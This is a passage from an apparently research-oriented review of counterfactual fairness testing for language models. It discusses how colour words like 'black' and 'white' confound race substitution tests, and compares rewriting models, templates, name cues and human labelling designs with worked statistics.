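Qian and colleagues trained a model to rewrite the sentence, using examples that people had edited. They first searched existing collections of text with a list of 785 terms, including first names, and with software that recognises names. They accepted a fairly high rate of false matches because people would read the texts afterwards.

Over five months, 524 crowdworkers then edited the texts in three stages, with a different worker at each stage. The first worker marked the words that revealed someone's gender, race or age, and could reject a text that had none. The second chose the group that each word named. The third rewrote the text for a different group, changing as little as possible. This produced PANDA, a set of 98,583 pairs. About 14,500 of them (14.7%) change race or ethnicity.

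Some wrong words got through anyway. When experts checked 300 pairs, they found a mistake from the first stage in 18.7%. In one pair, a worker had marked "questions" as a word about gender. In 25.7% of the pairs, the rewrite was incomplete or incorrect, often because the worker had missed a pronoun.

The rewriting model has 406 million parameters and takes as input a text, the word to change and the new group. Qian and colleagues compared its output with human rewrites of the same texts. They made the same comparison for AugLy and TextFlint, two tools that swap words by rule.

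| Method | BLEU (higher is better) | ROUGE-2 (higher is better) | Word edits needed to match the human version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting model | 86.7 | 90.9 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 87.2 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 78.3 | 9.25 |

BLEU and ROUGE-2 measure how many short word sequences two texts share. In one example, a woman kisses "her friends cheek". The rewriting model correctly changed this to "his friends cheek", AugLy changed it to "him friends cheek", and TextFlint left the sentence unchanged.

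The comparison provides little evidence about colour words, because 70% of the pairs in PANDA concern gender and the scores average over all the pairs. The paper criticises rules that turn "a white shirt" into "an Asian shirt", but does not report how often its own model makes that mistake. The model may make it for two reasons. First, crowdworkers read the texts for PANDA, but the researchers use a word list to choose which word to change when they rewrite a large collection automatically. If "white" is chosen in a sentence about a shirt, the model is told to change it. Second, the model was trained on few examples of leaving such a word alone, because the workers were supposed to remove those texts.

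The instruction gives the word to change but not its position, so in "a white man in a white shirt" the model must infer which "white" to replace. It may often succeed, since it was trained on human rewrites that change only the words that refer to the chosen person, but nobody has published a test on such sentences.

Qian and colleagues also use the model to measure fairness. Their fairscore is a flip rate with one rewritten copy per text, so lower is better. RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, had an average fairscore of 4.66 on five language tasks. Fine-tuning it on rewritten examples instead of the originals lowered the average to 3.23. They also trained a new model, FairBERTa, on a rewritten version of RoBERTa's entire training text. Its fairscore was 3.57 with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.19 with rewritten examples.

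The same rewriting model produced the training examples and the test copies, so part of the improvement could come from learning that model's patterns, including its mistakes. Results for race were less consistent on tests written independently. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence, and the ideal score is 50%. RoBERTa scored 53.9% and FairBERTa 57.6%. On HolisticBias, where lower is better, the score improved slightly, from 28.4% for RoBERTa to 27.6% for FairBERTa.

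### Asking a model to remove the group

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, a study by Google researchers, tried rewriting without a model trained for the task. The researchers gave online comments to LaMDA, a chatbot model with 137 billion parameters, along with an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". LaMDA wrote up to 16 versions of each comment. A program discarded those that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention the group, then selected the best of the rest.

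Three of the researchers then rated the results. A copy counted as good if it read fluently, no longer mentioned the group, deserved the same toxicity label as the original and scored at least 2 out of 4 for similarity of meaning. The table gives the percentages for comments about Islam. Polyjuice is an earlier rewriting system based on GPT-2.

| Method | Copies rated | Fluent | Group removed | Same label | Good overall |
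|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete listed words | 200 | 46.6 | 87.6 | 99.5 | 33.0 |
| Replace listed words | 200 | 96.5 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2 | 15.4 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| LaMDA | 191 | 95.7 | 71.1 | 96.3 | 62.3 |

Simple replacement did best, partly because the researchers had paired the words carefully by hand. On the study's other topics, LaMDA and replacement did about equally well. LaMDA produced good copies for 50.5% of comments about Judaism, 48.5% of those about sexual orientation and 36.4% of those about transgender people. The figures for replacement were 50%, 50% and 35%, based on only 20 comments per topic.

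LaMDA's main weakness was failing to remove the group, and much of this was due to the program that picked the best version. In a sample of 200 comments for which the chosen version failed, one researcher found a plausible alternative further down the list for 105. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* estimates that better selection would have raised the overall success rate to 75%. LaMDA is also old, and a current model would probably follow the instruction better.

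The study did not cover race, so it did not test "black" or "white". Replacement probably did well because words such as "Muslim" are rarely ambiguous, and it might do less well with colour words. The researchers also avoided false matches by using only comments that at least 80% of human labellers had tagged as mentioning the group. The same rule for race would probably have excluded a comment about a black car before it reached LaMDA.

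Even a perfect copy of this kind cannot show whether a model treats black and white drivers differently, and neither can deleting the word.

### Test pairs written by language models

In newer studies, a language model finds the identity term as well as replacing it. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) used four methods to make copies of 2,649 Dutch social media posts that each contained at least one of 85 group terms, including "zwart" (black) and "wit" (white).

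| Method | Copies |
|---|---|
| A language model chooses the terms and replacements itself | 15,175 |
| A language model works with the list of 85 terms | 21,562 |
| Word swaps selected with GPT-2's probabilities | 49,104 |
| Word swaps within the same category and part of speech | 20,393 |

When its instructions included the list, the language model changed "iemand zwart maken" to "iemand wit maken". The original, literally "to make someone black", is an idiom for discrediting a person, and the changed version is meaningless. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the model followed the list too strictly. Without the list, the model had more freedom and replaced a football club's colours (red, black and green) with "student, teacher and principal".

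The model made both errors even though it was given the whole sentence. The instructions may have made the errors more likely, because they specified five or seven copies of every post and gave no option to make none. A tester who wants a model to leave colours unchanged should probably let it answer that the post mentions no group. Bauer and colleagues add that more advanced models could give different results.

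Checking probabilities did not work well on the Dutch posts either. It kept roughly a fifth of the possible swaps, but the ones it kept included "coming out as young" for "coming out as a woman", as well as adjectives where Dutch requires nouns. This may be because OpenAI trained the original GPT-2, the scoring model, almost entirely on English, and Bauer and colleagues do not mention a Dutch version.

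They describe such errors from their own reading but do not report what share of the copies was valid. They compare classifiers trained on each set and suggest that the copies written by language models may have introduced noise, because those classifiers had an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.79 for the other two methods. But this difference seems to come from how the paper averages its results. The scores for its four categories of post imply that 0.61 is an unweighted average and that 0.79 must give more weight to the larger categories. The unweighted average is 0.61 to 0.63 for all the classifiers, including the one trained without copies.

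Fairness after training is not a good measure of whether pairs are valid either, because a classifier can learn to ignore group words even from sentences that make no sense. The swaps selected by probability, which included "coming out as young", gave the smallest average score gap of the four methods on a set of template sentences (0.10, compared with 0.24 before training).

### Asking a second model to check the pair

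A second language model can check each pair before the test uses it. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reworded biased questions to see whether chatbots would still refuse to answer them. Some changes added an introduction, such as a claim that the question was hypothetical, and others reversed the order of the two groups. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus whether the old and new questions meant essentially the same thing.

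In a sample of 534 reworded questions, Claude rejected 41, or 7.7%. The researchers read both the accepted and the rejected questions and agreed with every decision. Most of the rejected questions came from rewording with opposites, which had turned "support Hitler" into "don't condemn Hitler". Claude also rejected a pair in which "White people" and "Native American people" had changed places, which reversed the claim about whose reputation was worse.

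A substitution test would need to ask something other than whether the two sentences mean the same thing. "The black driver was stopped" and "The white driver was stopped" differ in meaning, so a model that judged equivalence correctly would reject this valid swap along with the invalid swap of a black car for a white one. The tester could instead ask whether the two texts differ only in the social group of the people they mention. That should exclude black and white cars, the Black House and the manly cartoon. The tester would still have to measure how often the checking model is right, because Salimian and colleagues got their good results on rewording, not on swaps of identity terms.

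Automatic fluency scores are a weaker substitute. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) used templates and rules to write sentences about people with several attributes, and judged their quality by how predictable they were to GPT-2 and how consistent their meaning was. One example changes a young male nurse who "is recognized" for patient care into a young female nurse who "is not recognized", and the tone of the model's answer is supposed to stay the same. Both sentences are fluent, but the second contains bad news, so a less cheerful answer is sensible. The test would count it as unfair.

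In another example, a swap from female to male also turns a beginner into a senior engineer and "severe financial hardship" into "financial hardship". The paper reports that GPT-4 failed on 73% of the pairs and Llama 3 on 69%, but these figures are hard to interpret if many pairs differ in more than the group.

### Extra changes and shared errors

Rewriting models make similar mistakes. Qian and colleagues' model changed a question about how many people lived in Warsaw in 1939 to ask how many women lived there, which has a different answer. LaMDA removed Islam from a comment by replacing "the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia, Qatar" with "the Democrats, Republicans, Supreme court". The new comment is about American politics, so a change in its toxicity score could have several causes.

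A program can find many of these changes by comparing the two versions word by word and flagging any difference beyond the identity term, its article and its pronouns. This would catch the added "not" and the promoted engineer, but it would also flag some good rewrites that had to change a name or a related word. It would not flag "black car" and "white car", because the only word that changed is on the list of identity terms.

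A tester can estimate the effect of the remaining changes by adapting the paraphrase comparison of Yang and colleagues and having the same model also rewrite each text without changing the group. If a classifier's label changes for 9% of texts when the rewrite changes the group and for 6% when it does not, only about 3 percentage points probably come from the change of group. This works only if both kinds of rewrite alter the rest of the text to a similar extent, and it does not reveal where a rewrite swapped a word that referred to a colour rather than a race.

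If the same model writes the pairs and is then tested on them, its errors can affect both steps, as they can with sense filters. Sentences in which the model misses the racial sense of "black" may drop out of the test. If the model instead interprets "black" as race in a chess comment, it may write a faulty pair and then give different results for the two sentences, so one error produces both the pair and false evidence of bias. A model may also avoid writing sentences about groups that its developer trained it to treat as sensitive, although some of those sentences are the ones most needed in a test.

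Using a writer and a checker from different developers makes such shared errors less likely, but their agreement does not prove that a pair is correct. Suppose the writing model makes a colour error in 10% of its pairs and the checking model misses 10% of such errors. If the two models err independently, 1% of the original pairs are colour errors that get through. If the checker instead misses half of the errors because it misreads the same sentences as the writer, 5% get through. The tester cannot work out which case applies from the number of rejected pairs without knowing how many errors the writer made, so someone has to label a sample by hand.

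## Labelling by people: accuracy, agreement and cost

A person who labels texts for a substitution test decides whether each matched word refers to people and, if so, to which group. The second decision matters because "the black sheep of the family" refers to a person but not to race. Like a sense filter, the labeller must judge one word at a marked position, not the whole sentence.

### Identity labels for news comments

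The best-known large example of such labelling is CivilComments, the collection on which Klu and Sethi tested their tool. Crowdworkers labelled 450,000 of its 1.8 million comments, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They read each comment and answered questions such as "What races or ethnicities are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list that included Black and White. Models trained on earlier labels preselected some of these comments so that the workers would often see a mention of a group.

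The label for each group is the fraction of raters who chose it. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports ten raters per comment, and more than 100 for some, but those figures are for toxicity ratings. The fraction shows how much raters disagreed but not how many there were, so 0.5 could mean two raters out of four or twenty out of forty. Users of the data often convert the fraction to yes or no. Klu and Sethi, for example, kept only labels with a score above 0.5, so a comment in which 40% of raters saw a reference to black people counted as having none.

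Raters can recognise references that a word list would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god". They did not mark which words they were responding to, but they labelled each group separately, which partly compensates. If a comment contains "white" once and no rater chose White, the word is probably a colour or a name. A researcher could use these labels to estimate how often "white" refers to race in news comments, although the preselection would make the estimate too high.

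Klu and Sethi noticed some incorrect labels, and *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* notes that raters seem to have used the gay and lesbian label for everyone who is not straight. Race labels could have a similar problem if some raters chose Black for any mention of an African country and others did not. The instructions have to specify in advance how to label such cases.

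### Helping annotators with highlighted words

Klu and Sethi also tested whether their automatic tool could help people label faster and more consistently. They chose 337 comments from CivilComments to bring out differences between versions of the tool, and balanced them across three categories (race, religion, and gender and sexuality). Annotators had to find the words associated with identity, assign each to a category and write a brief explanation. At least five people labelled each comment.

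One group of annotators saw only the text. A second group also saw the words the tool had matched and their categories. A third saw the matches left after the tool had tried to remove uses unrelated to identity. The second and third groups had to check the tool's suggestions and add any words it had missed.

| | Text only | Matched words | Matched words after disambiguation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 82.5 seconds | 45.5 seconds | 64 seconds |
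| Judgements needed | 2,623 | 1,981 | 1,905 |
| Total time | 60 hours | 25 hours | 34 hours |
| Raw agreement | 40.4% | 76.4% | 62.7% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The second row shows how many judgements were needed to reach an agreement threshold of 0.7. Without help, this took almost eight judgements per comment. The total time is not in the paper; it is the product of the first two rows. It is approximate because the time per judgement is an average that leaves out the fastest and slowest quarters.

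Gwet's AC1 measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here it is almost the same as raw agreement, presumably because annotators had so many possible answers that they would rarely agree by chance. Chance agreement is much more likely when people answer yes or no about one word. If the answers were evenly split, an AC1 of 0.76 would correspond to raw agreement of 88%.

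The paper is not entirely clear about what the third group saw. The main text describes the suggestions shown to this group as matches with disambiguation, but the appendix describes them as identity groups with connotations (whether a term is neutral or insulting). The context filter may therefore not be the only cause of the difference between the two assisted groups.

### More accurate or only more alike

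If a tool highlights "black" in "black coffee" and suggests race, five hurried annotators may all accept the suggestion, and so agree perfectly while all being wrong. Klu and Sethi's experiment can't rule this out, because they treated the unaided annotators' answers as correct. By that standard, aided answers could never be more accurate than unaided ones.

The annotators who saw every matched word had an F1 of 87.4% against the unaided answers. This figure seems to be based on few labels, because the appendix lists 17 errors, which at that F1 implies only about 59 correct labels. For race, it lists three errors with matched words and five with disambiguation, too few to show which method is better.

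Some of the extra agreement from highlighting probably reflects more accurate labelling. People searching a whole comment will overlook words, and different people will overlook different ones, so highlighting can correct these omissions. But this matters little in a substitution test, where the program has already found the word and the labeller only has to decide what it means.

In a second experiment, Klu and Sethi asked people to rate the toxicity of 298 comments. Showing the identity group and connotation of each term raised agreement by 14%, but Klu and Sethi warn that such hints may bias the labels. Each judgement took 33 seconds without hints, 46 with both, and 60 with the identity group alone. Highlighting therefore seems to save annotators time when it completes part of their task, but to slow them down when it only gives them more to read.

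The same doubt applies to other assisted labelling. *RDMA* (2025), a study of rare diseases in hospital records, compared a human annotator's decisions with two sets of labels. On a scale similar to AC1, agreement was 0.454 with earlier labels made without the study's tool and 0.810 with labels made with it. The paper presents the increase as an improvement in quality. But the annotator appears to have also worked on the assisted labels, so some of the increase may only reflect the annotator's consistency.

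A better test would start with a few hundred texts that experts had labelled carefully, and include some deliberately wrong suggestions. If people shown "race" for "black coffee" chose race more often than people shown nothing, the suggestions would be making the labels less accurate. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to underline the matched word and leave the answer blank.

### Agreement when most answers are the same

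Two trained people can agree very well on whether posts are about race. For *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) collected 527 million Reddit posts about six social distinctions, including the one between black and white people. They began with keyword matches, then trained a classifier for each distinction on about 1,500 posts that two people had rated as relevant or irrelevant. They added rules to remove errors that the classifiers kept making, such as the name "Walter White". People checked random samples throughout, and the researchers continued until less than 10% of the posts were irrelevant.

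In the final check for race, two people read 150 comments and agreed on 97.3% of them. The share of irrelevant comments was 8.0% if both people had to approve a comment for it to count as relevant, and 5.3% if one approval was enough. So both people accepted 138 comments, both rejected 8, and they disagreed about 4.

Hemmatian and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance:

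κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each person accepted about 93% of the comments, so two people accepting that share at random would agree 87.6% of the time. This gives

κ = (0.973 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) ≈ 0.79

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and would be about 0.97 for the same 150 comments. The gap is even larger for age, where the raters agreed on 98 of 100 comments. AC1 would be 0.98, but kappa was 0. One rater had rejected two comments and the other none, and in that case kappa counts all the agreement as chance. Testers therefore can't compare an AC1 from one study with a kappa from another, and should publish the counts behind either figure.

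The ISAAC check also covered only posts that the classifiers and rules had kept, so it estimates precision but not recall. The researchers had tuned the retrained classifiers to exclude borderline posts.

### Race in hospital notes

Medical notes are also hard for people to label, because they use colour words in phrases such as "white blood cells" and "black stools". The most detailed labelling of race in such notes is the C-REACT collection by Bear Don't Walk and colleagues, in which two separate groups of people labelled 17,281 sentences.

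Four people without medical training marked the exact words that indicated a patient's country, language, race or ethnicity. Two people marked each sentence until their agreement reached an F1 of 0.85, and the team revised the instructions during this process. The researchers used F1 because kappa requires a count of the cases that both people left unmarked, and there is no definite count when a mark can cover any stretch of words.

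Ten doctors then assigned race and ethnicity categories to whole sentences. All ten labelled the same 5,834 sentences, of which 4,834 had marked words and 1,000 did not. They split the other 11,447 among themselves. The researchers compared each doctor's labels with the majority label of the other nine. For categories with at least 300 sentences, every doctor had a kappa of at least 0.61, and half had at least 0.81.

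The marked words are more useful for a substitution test than the doctors' categories because they show what to swap. The doctors also assigned a race to some sentences that had no marked words but mentioned things like food, occupation or war. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues do not regard such mentions as evidence of race, but they kept the labels so that others could judge.

Nobody seems to have reported how the annotators handled phrases such as "white count" or "black stool". Researchers with access to the data could find out by searching for sentences in which "black" or "white" appears but the annotators didn't mark it. These sentences would make good test cases for a sense filter, but their share of the sample would not apply to hospital notes in general, because the sample favoured racial keywords.

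Labelling a small sample could also help explain a result in *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), which searched 1.2 trillion tokens of online training text for racial terms near the names of 18 diseases. Terms for black people made up 45.7% of the racial terms found, although black people are about 12% of the US population. The paper suggests that uses of "black" as a colour may explain part of the excess. Another part may come from writers who mention a patient's race mainly when the patient is not white. Labelling 400 of the matches for "black" would show how much of the excess comes from uses of the word as a colour.

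Checking a sample is also useful when a program deletes words. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) used pattern matching to remove racial terms from over four million nursing notes. A pattern that matches every "black" would turn "black stool", a possible sign of internal bleeding, into "stool". There are too many notes to check by hand, but a person could read a few hundred deletions to see whether this happens often.

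### A cheaper way to label 10,000 pairs

A tester can correct a flip rate for colour words without labelling every pair. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 counterfactual pairs, the model's decision flips on 460. The raw flip rate is 4.6%, but it combines flips where the word refers to race with flips where it refers to colour.

The flip rate on race uses is

r = flips on race uses / number of race uses

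The tester can count the numerator of r exactly by labelling all 460 flips. Suppose 400 of them are race uses. An estimate is enough for the denominator, so the tester labels a random sample of 400 pairs from the full 10,000 and finds that 160 of them, or 40%, are race uses. This suggests that the full set has about 4,000 race uses, so r is about 400 / 4,000 = 10%.

The main uncertainty comes from the random sample. Its 95% margin of error is

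1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

The true share of race uses is therefore probably between 35.2% and 44.8%, which puts r between about 8.9% and 11.4%. This range is for these 10,000 pairs and would have to be somewhat wider to cover other texts of the same kind.

At the unaided speed in Klu and Sethi's experiment, with five people per text, the cost is:

| What people label | Texts | Hours |
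|---|---|---|
| All flips and 400 random pairs | up to 860 | 99 |
| All flips and 1,600 random pairs | up to 2,060 | 236 |
| Every pair | 10,000 | 1,146 |

The larger random sample halves the margin of error and narrows the range for r to about 9.4–10.6%. The number of texts is a maximum because some random pairs will also be flips, which need labelling only once.

Labelling 860 random pairs would cost as much as the first design and estimate r less precisely. Only about 344 of the pairs would be race uses, and about 34 of those would be flips, so the range for r would be roughly 7% to 13%. Labelling every flip avoids this problem because flips are rare and this design includes them all.

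Labelling could take much less than 99 hours. Klu and Sethi's annotators had to search whole comments and explain their choices, which takes longer than judging one underlined word. Two labellers per text may also be enough, with a third only when they disagree. If they disagreed on 10% of the texts, the work would take about 41 hours even at the same speed.

When the tester compares several models on the same pairs, the random sample needs labelling only once, and each new model adds only the flips that nobody has labelled yet. Labellers should see the flips and the random pairs mixed together, without the model's output. Otherwise someone who knows that a pair flipped might look harder for a racial meaning.

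Labelling errors also affect the result, though the effect can be small. If labellers misread 5% of race uses as colour and 5% of colour uses as race, they would count 383 race flips instead of 400 and estimate 4,100 race uses instead of 4,000. The measured flip rate would be 9.3% instead of 10%.

### Texts that people cannot settle

Some words are unclear only because the labeller lacks context or knowledge. "I never trust the black ones" could be about cats or people, and the post it replies to may show which. *A Dictionary-based Approach to Racism Detection in Dutch Social Media* (2016) gives an example that depends on history. A commenter accuses a mayor of supporting "zwartzakken", literally "black sacks", because they vote for him. The word is slang for people who collaborated with the German occupiers in the Second World War, though it looks like an insult for people of colour.

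Adding labellers may not help with such a word. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99% of the time. But if none of them knows the slang, all five may choose the same wrong answer. Adding one labeller who knows the region would help more than adding four who don't.

The writer of a pun intends both meanings, so a labeller who has to choose one will be half wrong. If a black comedian calls a show "Black Comedy", the title refers to both dark humour and the comedian. Changing it to "White Comedy" changes the group but also destroys the joke. Writers can also use double meanings to make a racist remark that they can later deny, and then even the full context may not show what they meant.

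Studies often count unclear cases as one of the other answers. *ISAAC* treated unclear ratings as irrelevant when training its classifiers, but treated the remaining disagreements as relevant. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* discarded tied votes on its rewritten comments and treated a majority for "unsure" as "no". Such rules are convenient, but they hide how much the result depends on the unclear texts.

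A tester can instead keep "unclear" as a separate answer and calculate the flip rate under different assumptions. Suppose that the 400 random pairs include 160 race uses and 20 unclear pairs, and that the 460 flips include 400 race uses and 15 unclear pairs. Scaling up from the random pairs gives an estimate of about 500 unclear pairs in the full test.

| Treatment of unclear pairs | Flip rate on race uses |
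|---|---|
| None refers to race | 400 / 4,000 = 10.0% |
| All refer to race | 415 / 4,500 = 9.2% |
| Only those that flipped refer to race | 415 / 4,015 = 10.3% |
| Only those that did not flip refer to race | 400 / 4,485 = 8.9% |

The unclear pairs could therefore move the flip rate anywhere between 8.9% and 10.3%, before sampling error. If a company required a rate below 10%, its decision could depend on those pairs, so the tester would do better to report the range than to force a vote on each pun.

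## Tests that avoid the ambiguous words

Testers who write their own test sentences can avoid the ambiguity of "black" from the start. They can put the word where it can only describe a person, replace it with a term that names no colour, or give the person a name that suggests a race. Each method excludes phrases like "black car", where the word describes an object's colour, but also changes what the test measures.

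### Sentences with a slot for race

A template is a fixed text with a slot for the identity term, such as "I am a ___ person". In that slot, "black" and "white" can only refer to race. The rest of the text can safely mention a white shirt or white blood cells, because the program changes only the slot.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used templates to test Claude 2.0, a language model from their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model list 96 kinds of decision that someone might put to an AI system, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. The model then wrote a template for each, with slots for age, race and gender. Each template describes a person and ends with a yes-or-no question to which "yes" is meant to be the better answer for that person.

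The researchers read all 96 templates and kept 70. They removed those about children or students, which could have produced "a 90-year-old child", and those in which "yes" did not clearly benefit the person. Filling the 70 templates with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts. Paid raters also checked 135 filled prompts made from 29 of the templates and scored them an average of 4.76 out of 5 for being well written and sensible.

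For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability p that Claude would answer "yes", and converted it to log odds:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The discrimination score is the average difference in log odds between a group and a baseline, here a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 corresponds to a rise in probability from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%.

In 2023, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups over the baseline, and disfavoured people over 60. Some added instructions, such as a warning that discrimination was illegal, reduced these differences. The two most effective instructions brought the average score down to about 0.15, which would raise a probability of 50% to 54%. Claude 2.0 is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but Anthropic published the prompts and testers can still use them.

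The templates fix the meaning of "white" but do not isolate race completely. The researchers wrote "Black" with a capital and "white" without one, so the two versions differ in capitalisation too. They also had a language model fill the slots and correct minor grammar or flow problems, which could have changed other words.

### When "white" is the unusual word

English-language writers often mention that someone is black, but seldom that someone is white. Linguists call this markedness. Writers mark the group they see as a departure from the norm and leave the default group unstated. A template has to name both groups, so it produces phrases such as "a White CEO" where most writers would put "a CEO". A model might react to the unusual wording as well as to the race.

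In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2026), Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues looked for signs of this in RoBERTa, OPT, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with up to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model to classify sentences as negative, neutral or positive, then ran it on three sets of templates about six racial groups. One set, called Amazon, came from *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021).

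For each group, they calculated how often a model wrongly called a sentence negative, and subtracted the average for all six groups:

gap = error rate for the group − average error rate of the groups

They did the same for sentences that a model wrongly called positive. The table gives the results for the White group.

| Templates | Example | Sentences about White people | Wrongly negative | Wrongly positive |
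|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | It was a splendid show of White heritage. | 300 | above average for most models | below average for all models |
| NS-Prompts | A White cartoonist is a person who… | 4,440 | above average for RoBERTa and Llama 2, near average for the others | below average for all models |
| Regard | [White person] was a pimp. | 505 | above average for many models | below average for many models |

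Taken at face value, the results show that these models were biased against white people, often about as much as against African Americans. The difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of wrongly negative answers averaged 20.7 percentage points for Llama 2 13B but only 2.0 for the newer Llama 3 8B.

The White group was at one of the two extremes 58% of the time for wrongly negative answers and 100% of the time for wrongly positive ones. If all six groups were equally likely to be at an extreme, each would be there 33% of the time. Some of the excess may come from the number of terms used for each group. Judging by the sentence counts, the White group had one term and most other groups had two or three, and averaging over several terms tends to pull a group towards the middle.

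Six models, including Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave broadly similar results when they classified the Amazon sentences from a prompt alone, without the extra training. The same pattern appeared for heterosexual people and men, whose identities writers also tend to leave unstated. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024), cites older hints of the effect, such as DeepMind's Gopher model classifying texts about "Black", "White" and "Muslim" groups as toxic more often than texts about others.

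Kohankhaki and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that markedness is the cause. To do that, someone would probably have to train a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race consistently. Praise for "White heritage" sounds like white supremacist writing, so a model might instead be reacting to what the phrase usually means rather than to its rarity. The job descriptions partly support this explanation, because most of the newer models did not call a White cartoonist's job negative unusually often. But all the models were less likely to call these neutral sentences positive, which the supremacist association explains less well.

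Nobody seems to have published a direct reply or repeated the experiment on current models. If the effect is real, it could change how to interpret the Claude 2.0 result. Tamkin and colleagues compared every other race with "white", so if the word "white" itself made "yes" less likely, all four other groups would appear to be favoured. They found that pattern but suggest other causes, such as training against racism that generalised too far. Their prompts always indicated a race, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

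Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version that does not state the race. The approval rates in this example are invented.

| Description | Approved |
|---|---|
| an accountant | 70% |
| a white accountant | 66% |
| a Black accountant | 71% |

The two labelled versions differ by 5 points, 4 from adding "white" and 1 from adding "Black". A test with only these two versions would suggest that the model favours black applicants. But the unlabelled version is not a perfect substitute for a white applicant, because readers and models may interpret it as describing people of various races.

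### "African American", "Caucasian" and other replacements

A tester can also use racial labels that do not name a colour. "African American" and "Caucasian" rarely describe an object's colour, so even a simple word search for them would seldom mistake a colour for a race. But they do not cover quite the same people as "black" and "white". A black Londoner is not African American, and "Caucasian" can also mean someone from the Caucasus. "Caucasian" also sounds more like a police report or a medical form than ordinary conversation.

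Replacing one group's name with another's can easily change more than race, as pairs in existing tests show. *RedditBias* (2021), a test for chatbots, pairs "african american" with "anglo american", a phrase that people use more often for relations between Britain and the United States. It also pairs "caucasians" with "negroes", which is now offensive, so a model could react to the insult.

*Mind Your Bias* (2022) uses longer lists. One includes "European American" and "Albanian American", and the other includes "Nigerian American", "Egyptian American" and "South African American". US official statistics long counted people of Egyptian descent as white, and a South African American can also be white. The lists therefore compare European with African origins rather than white people with black people.

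There seems to be no good experiment that changes only the term used for a group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) comes closest. It measures how well toxicity classifiers separate toxic from harmless comments for individual identity terms. In one set of results, where 1 is a perfect score, the classifiers scored 0.99 to 1.00 for "african american", 0.98 to 1.00 for "black" and 0.97 to 1.00 for "white". These differences are small, but the scores measure how a classifier ranks many comments, not how its rating of a single comment changes when "African American" replaces "black".

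Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, have data for a better comparison. They added descriptions of the user, including "Black", "Black American", "African American", "White" and "White American", to requests for advice. With the gender and nationality variants, there were about 332,000 prompts. Their main results pool the terms for each race, but someone could use their published data to compare the terms without running the models again.

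Such a comparison would help a tester judge how much of an ordinary flip rate comes from wording, much as paraphrases did in Yang and colleagues' study of medical exam questions.

### Names that suggest a race

Testers can use names to suggest race without any racial term, as long as they avoid surnames such as White and Black. The method comes from studies of human employers. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious CVs in the early 2000s. Reply rates differed substantially depending on the race the name suggested.

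A name tests a model's treatment of race only if the model associates the name with a race. Tonneau and colleagues checked this in a study of 14.8 million prompts by separately asking each model to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer had broken the law, and the right answer never depended on the user's race. Some prompts gave a label or a first name in a line before the question, while others used African American English or began with an earlier chat.

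| Sign that the user is black | Llama 3.1 8B answered "Black" | OLMo 2 7B answered "Black" | GPT-5.2 answered "Black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "Black male" | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | close to 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Earlier chat by a black user | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

When names were used to signal race, the models gave black and white users nearly the same advice on average. The models may treat the groups equally, or they may seldom have inferred race from the name. GPT-5.2's salary suggestions varied by about $1,240 with the race the model inferred, but by only about $240 with the race the researchers meant to signal. A model's guess is also only a partial guide to how its advice will vary. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from African American English, yet the dialect changed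 its advice more than it changed the other models'.

The choice between labels, names and other signs can reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and task. In eight, at least one sign suggested an advantage for black users while another suggested a disadvantage. A tester who used only one kind of sign would have disagreed with the majority about the direction 32.4% of the time.

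People can also miss the race a name is meant to indicate. Tamkin and colleagues asked raters which race most people would associate with each name. The raters chose the intended race for all the white and Asian names but only 57.8% of the black ones, and had trouble with names such as "Jada Williams". When the study used names instead of labels, Claude 2.0's preference for non-white people was much smaller, and its preference for black people was no longer statistically significant. If Claude recognised black names only as often as the raters did, and reacted only to those it recognised, the measured effect would be about 58% of the real one.

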